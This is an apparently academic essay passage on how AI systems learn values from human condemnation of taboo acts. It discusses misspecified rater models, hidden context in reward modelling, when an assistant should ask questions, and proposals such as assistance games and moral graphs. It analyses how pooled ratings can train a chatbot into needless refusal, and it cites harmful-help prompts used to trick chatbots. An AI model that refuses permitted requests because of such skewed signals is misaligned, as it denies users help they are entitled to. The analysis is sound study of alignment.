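The constant *c* measures how sharply the data favour one set of values over others. Smoothness here means roughly that once an option starts losing appeal as someone's values shift in one direction, it doesn't regain appeal as they shift further. If this holds, a better model of people guarantees a smaller upper limit on the error. In simulated tasks and a computer game with human players, small mistakes in the model did not lead to large mistakes about values.

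In the formula for condemnation, the learner's error shrinks gradually as the designer's assumed bias approaches the true one. If the true bias against an act is 2 and the designer assumes 1.5, the learner overestimates the taboo weight *t* by 0.5. If he assumes no bias, it overestimates *t* by 2. But he can't tell from the verdicts alone whether he is getting closer to the true bias.

Ignoring a person's bias can harm a learner's conclusions more than the bias itself does. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which the learner either knew what kind of irrationality a person had or assumed that she was rational apart from random slips. The wrong assumption impaired the learner's conclusions far more than switching from one kind of irrationality to another did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a bigger one further off. A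 learner that thinks she saw both will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good.

The learner can also be wrong about which answers a person could have given. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages and buys the flashy one. A robot that doesn't account for this concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot takes her choice for the worst one available and infers the opposite of what she wants. A rating form that offers only "wrong" and "OK" creates a milder version. Someone who thinks eating the dog was wrong but nobody else's business has to choose "wrong", and the learner may assume that she rejected a more tolerant answer that the form didn't include.

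The same paper finds that some mistakes of this kind do much less harm than others, so a designer who can't avoid mistakes may be able to choose the safer ones. For condemnation, it seems safer to include a bias that turns out to be zero than to leave out one that isn't. Including an unneeded bias makes the learner less certain, so it may ask an unnecessary question, while leaving out a real one makes it confident of a value the person may not hold.

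### Pooling people who condemn for different reasons

Developers usually combine the answers of many raters, which adds another difficulty. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't in the data the reward model receives, such as the rater's identity, mood or reasons. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poor students. If developers train the chatbot on its users' ratings, it will mention the grant less often, and the poor students who depend on the grant will lose a great deal.

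Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, regardless of how strongly people prefer it. They also prove that no method can always recover the average strength of people's preferences from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking is still correct if the hidden context varies in the same way for every answer. Disgust at a taboo doesn't vary this way, because it affects only the answers that help with the taboo act.

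In a hypothetical example, 100 raters compare three replies to the family with the dead dog: a recipe, a recipe with safety checks, and a refusal. Forty raters are worried about harm, so they rank the recipe with checks first, then the refusal, then the plain recipe. Thirty object to eating a companion and rank the refusal first, then the recipe with checks, then the plain recipe. The other thirty are only disgusted and give the same ranking as the second group, but after some thought they would put the recipe with checks first and the refusal last. The table shows each reply's average win rate against the other two.

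| Reply | Raters' actual answers | If the disgusted raters had thought it over |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80% | 50% |
| Recipe with safety checks | 70% | 85% |
| Plain recipe | 0% | 15% |

The best reply depends on thirty people whose answers look exactly like those of the thirty who object on principle. A chatbot trained with a reward model fitted to the actual answers will learn to refuse.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the model to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that hidden context is affecting the ratings. They tested this on ratings in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% for both together, so the method detected the mixture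 without anyone identifying it beforehand.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then had the model judge each answer by the low end of its range of scores. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and one of the cautious versions did so 13% of the time. For taboo acts, this caution nearly gives a veto to the people who condemn most strongly, because an answer that some raters hate gets a low score even if most would accept it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

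The method also can't detect when raters give the same answer for different reasons. If every rater chose the refusal, some out of worry and others on principle, the range would be narrow and nothing would suggest a need to ask why.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the woman in the invented example runs a cookery forum and uses an assistant to moderate it. A family asks the forum how to cook their dog, which was killed by a car. The assistant has established that the meat is safe and that nobody in the family minds. It knows that she condemns such acts, but it hasn't asked whether she wants that reaction to count, so its probabilities are still 0.52, 0.03 and 0.45.

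If the assistant leaves the post up and she objects to the act in itself, it has wrongly permitted something, for a loss of 4. If it removes the post and her reaction was an error, or depended on a harm the assistant has ruled out, it has wrongly forbidden something, for a loss of 5. Asking her a question that settles the matter carries a loss of 1, for her time and the delay.

| Action | When it is a mistake | Expected loss |
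|---|---|---|
| Leave the post up | She objects to the act in itself | 0.45 × 4 = 1.80 |
| Remove the post | Error or harm belief | 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 |
| Ask a decisive question | Never | 1 |

The assistant should therefore ask her. If it can't reach her, it should leave the post up, even though the chance that she has a terminal objection is almost even. With these losses, removing the post is better only when that chance exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56.

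A real answer seldom settles the matter, though. If she says she wants her reaction to count, the assistant will put the probability of a terminal value at 0.70 and remove the post, but it will be wrong 30% of the time. If she says no, it will leave the post up and be wrong 10% of the time. Weighted by how likely each answer is, these mistakes carry an average penalty of about 1.03 points. Adding 1 point for asking gives 2.03, which is worse than leaving the post up without asking. At this level of reliability, the question is worth asking only if the penalty for asking is less than about three quarters of a point.

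Asking is more worthwhile if she will face the same issue again. When one answer guides ten decisions, the burden of asking is only a tenth of a point per decision, so even an unreliable question is worth asking. A system that serves many people over a long time should therefore ask more than a single decision would justify, provided that it doesn't wear them out.

### Proposals for learners that remain unsure

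The forum assistant behaves much like a machine in an assistance game, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016. In such a game, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, so the machine does best by staying uncertain, watching her, and consulting her when the stakes justify it. Ryan Carey objected in 2018 that this deference depends on the machine's model being right. If a designer gives the error reading a probability of zero, no answer can raise it. The machine will then put more weight on the taboo with each condemnation, and will soon assign little value to asking whether she wants the reaction to count.

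Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal values. Armstrong later proposed giving authority to people's preferences about their own preferences. As *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the plan, the learner collects many small preferences, each tied to how the person pictured the situation. It sorts them by level, with preferences about other preferences above preferences about the world, and combines them from the top down. A woman's wish to be less judgmental would then affect how much her condemnation of the family counts.

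This suits people who disown a reaction, and it gives the learner a reason to ask about reflective endorsement. But a wish about one's reactions can be just as hard to explain as the reactions. Someone may want to be disgusted by incest because she grew up in a community that admired such disgust, and the learner would then need to know whether that wish was a mistake. There is also nothing to check the result against, because it depends on how the designer chose to combine the preferences.

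*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes collecting the values behind people's verdicts. The procedure records these values on "values cards" and links the cards in a "moral graph". Each link means that people consider one value wiser than another in a given situation. For the family's question, one card might be about respecting an animal that trusted you, and another about letting people grieve in their own way. The learner can apply these values to new cases, which it couldn't do with a bare verdict.

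But dumbfounded people can't say what value lies behind their verdict, so if an interviewer drafts a card for them, they may accept it as readily as the people in the park accepted their altered answers. Leaving the card blank would be more honest in such cases. A community may also consider a prejudice wise, so the links need as much scrutiny as the cards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow norms that people with different values can agree on. This is useful for taboo acts because people can agree on a norm without agreeing on the reasons for it. People who fear harm, people who object on principle and the family itself might all accept a norm that lets a cookery forum answer the question under a clear warning. Such agreement seems plausible because many of the people Haidt interviewed condemned acts that they would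 not stop.

People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people *would* agree on, and that agreeing on norms is easier than ranking every possible outcome. But *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which supports the same general approach, concedes that we can seldom work out what people would agree to under ideal conditions. It recommends approximations that take less effort, chosen to suit the time and information available. It also assumes that an agreement should aim at mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare. A system that measures benefit by preferences still has to decide whether unexplained condemnation expresses a preference, a question that relying on agreement seemed to avoid.

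### How much a value should count

Even if a learner established that the woman objects to eating dogs in itself, it would still need to work out how much her objection should count against the family's wishes. She can reasonably set the rules on her own forum, but she has a much weaker claim to set them in the family's kitchen.

Adding up preferences can hide this difference. Suppose a thousand strangers each object to the family's dinner with a weight of 0.01, and the family would lose 5 if the dinner were prevented. The objections add up to 10, so a system that minimised the total loss would prevent the dinner. Baron and Leshner describe a more extreme case, in which one person who claims an infinite value outweighs everybody else. In the same way, a majority's distaste could outweigh what a gay couple would lose if their relationship were banned.

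A designer could rule out such results by letting the system restrict people only to prevent harm to others. But he would have to define harm, and the strangers may say that knowing about the dinner harms them. Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that judgments about harm depend on judgments about people's rights. On Raz's view, the designer has to decide whether the strangers have any right to control what the family eats before he can say whether the dinner harms them. Evidence about why they condemn the dinner can't settle whether they have that right.
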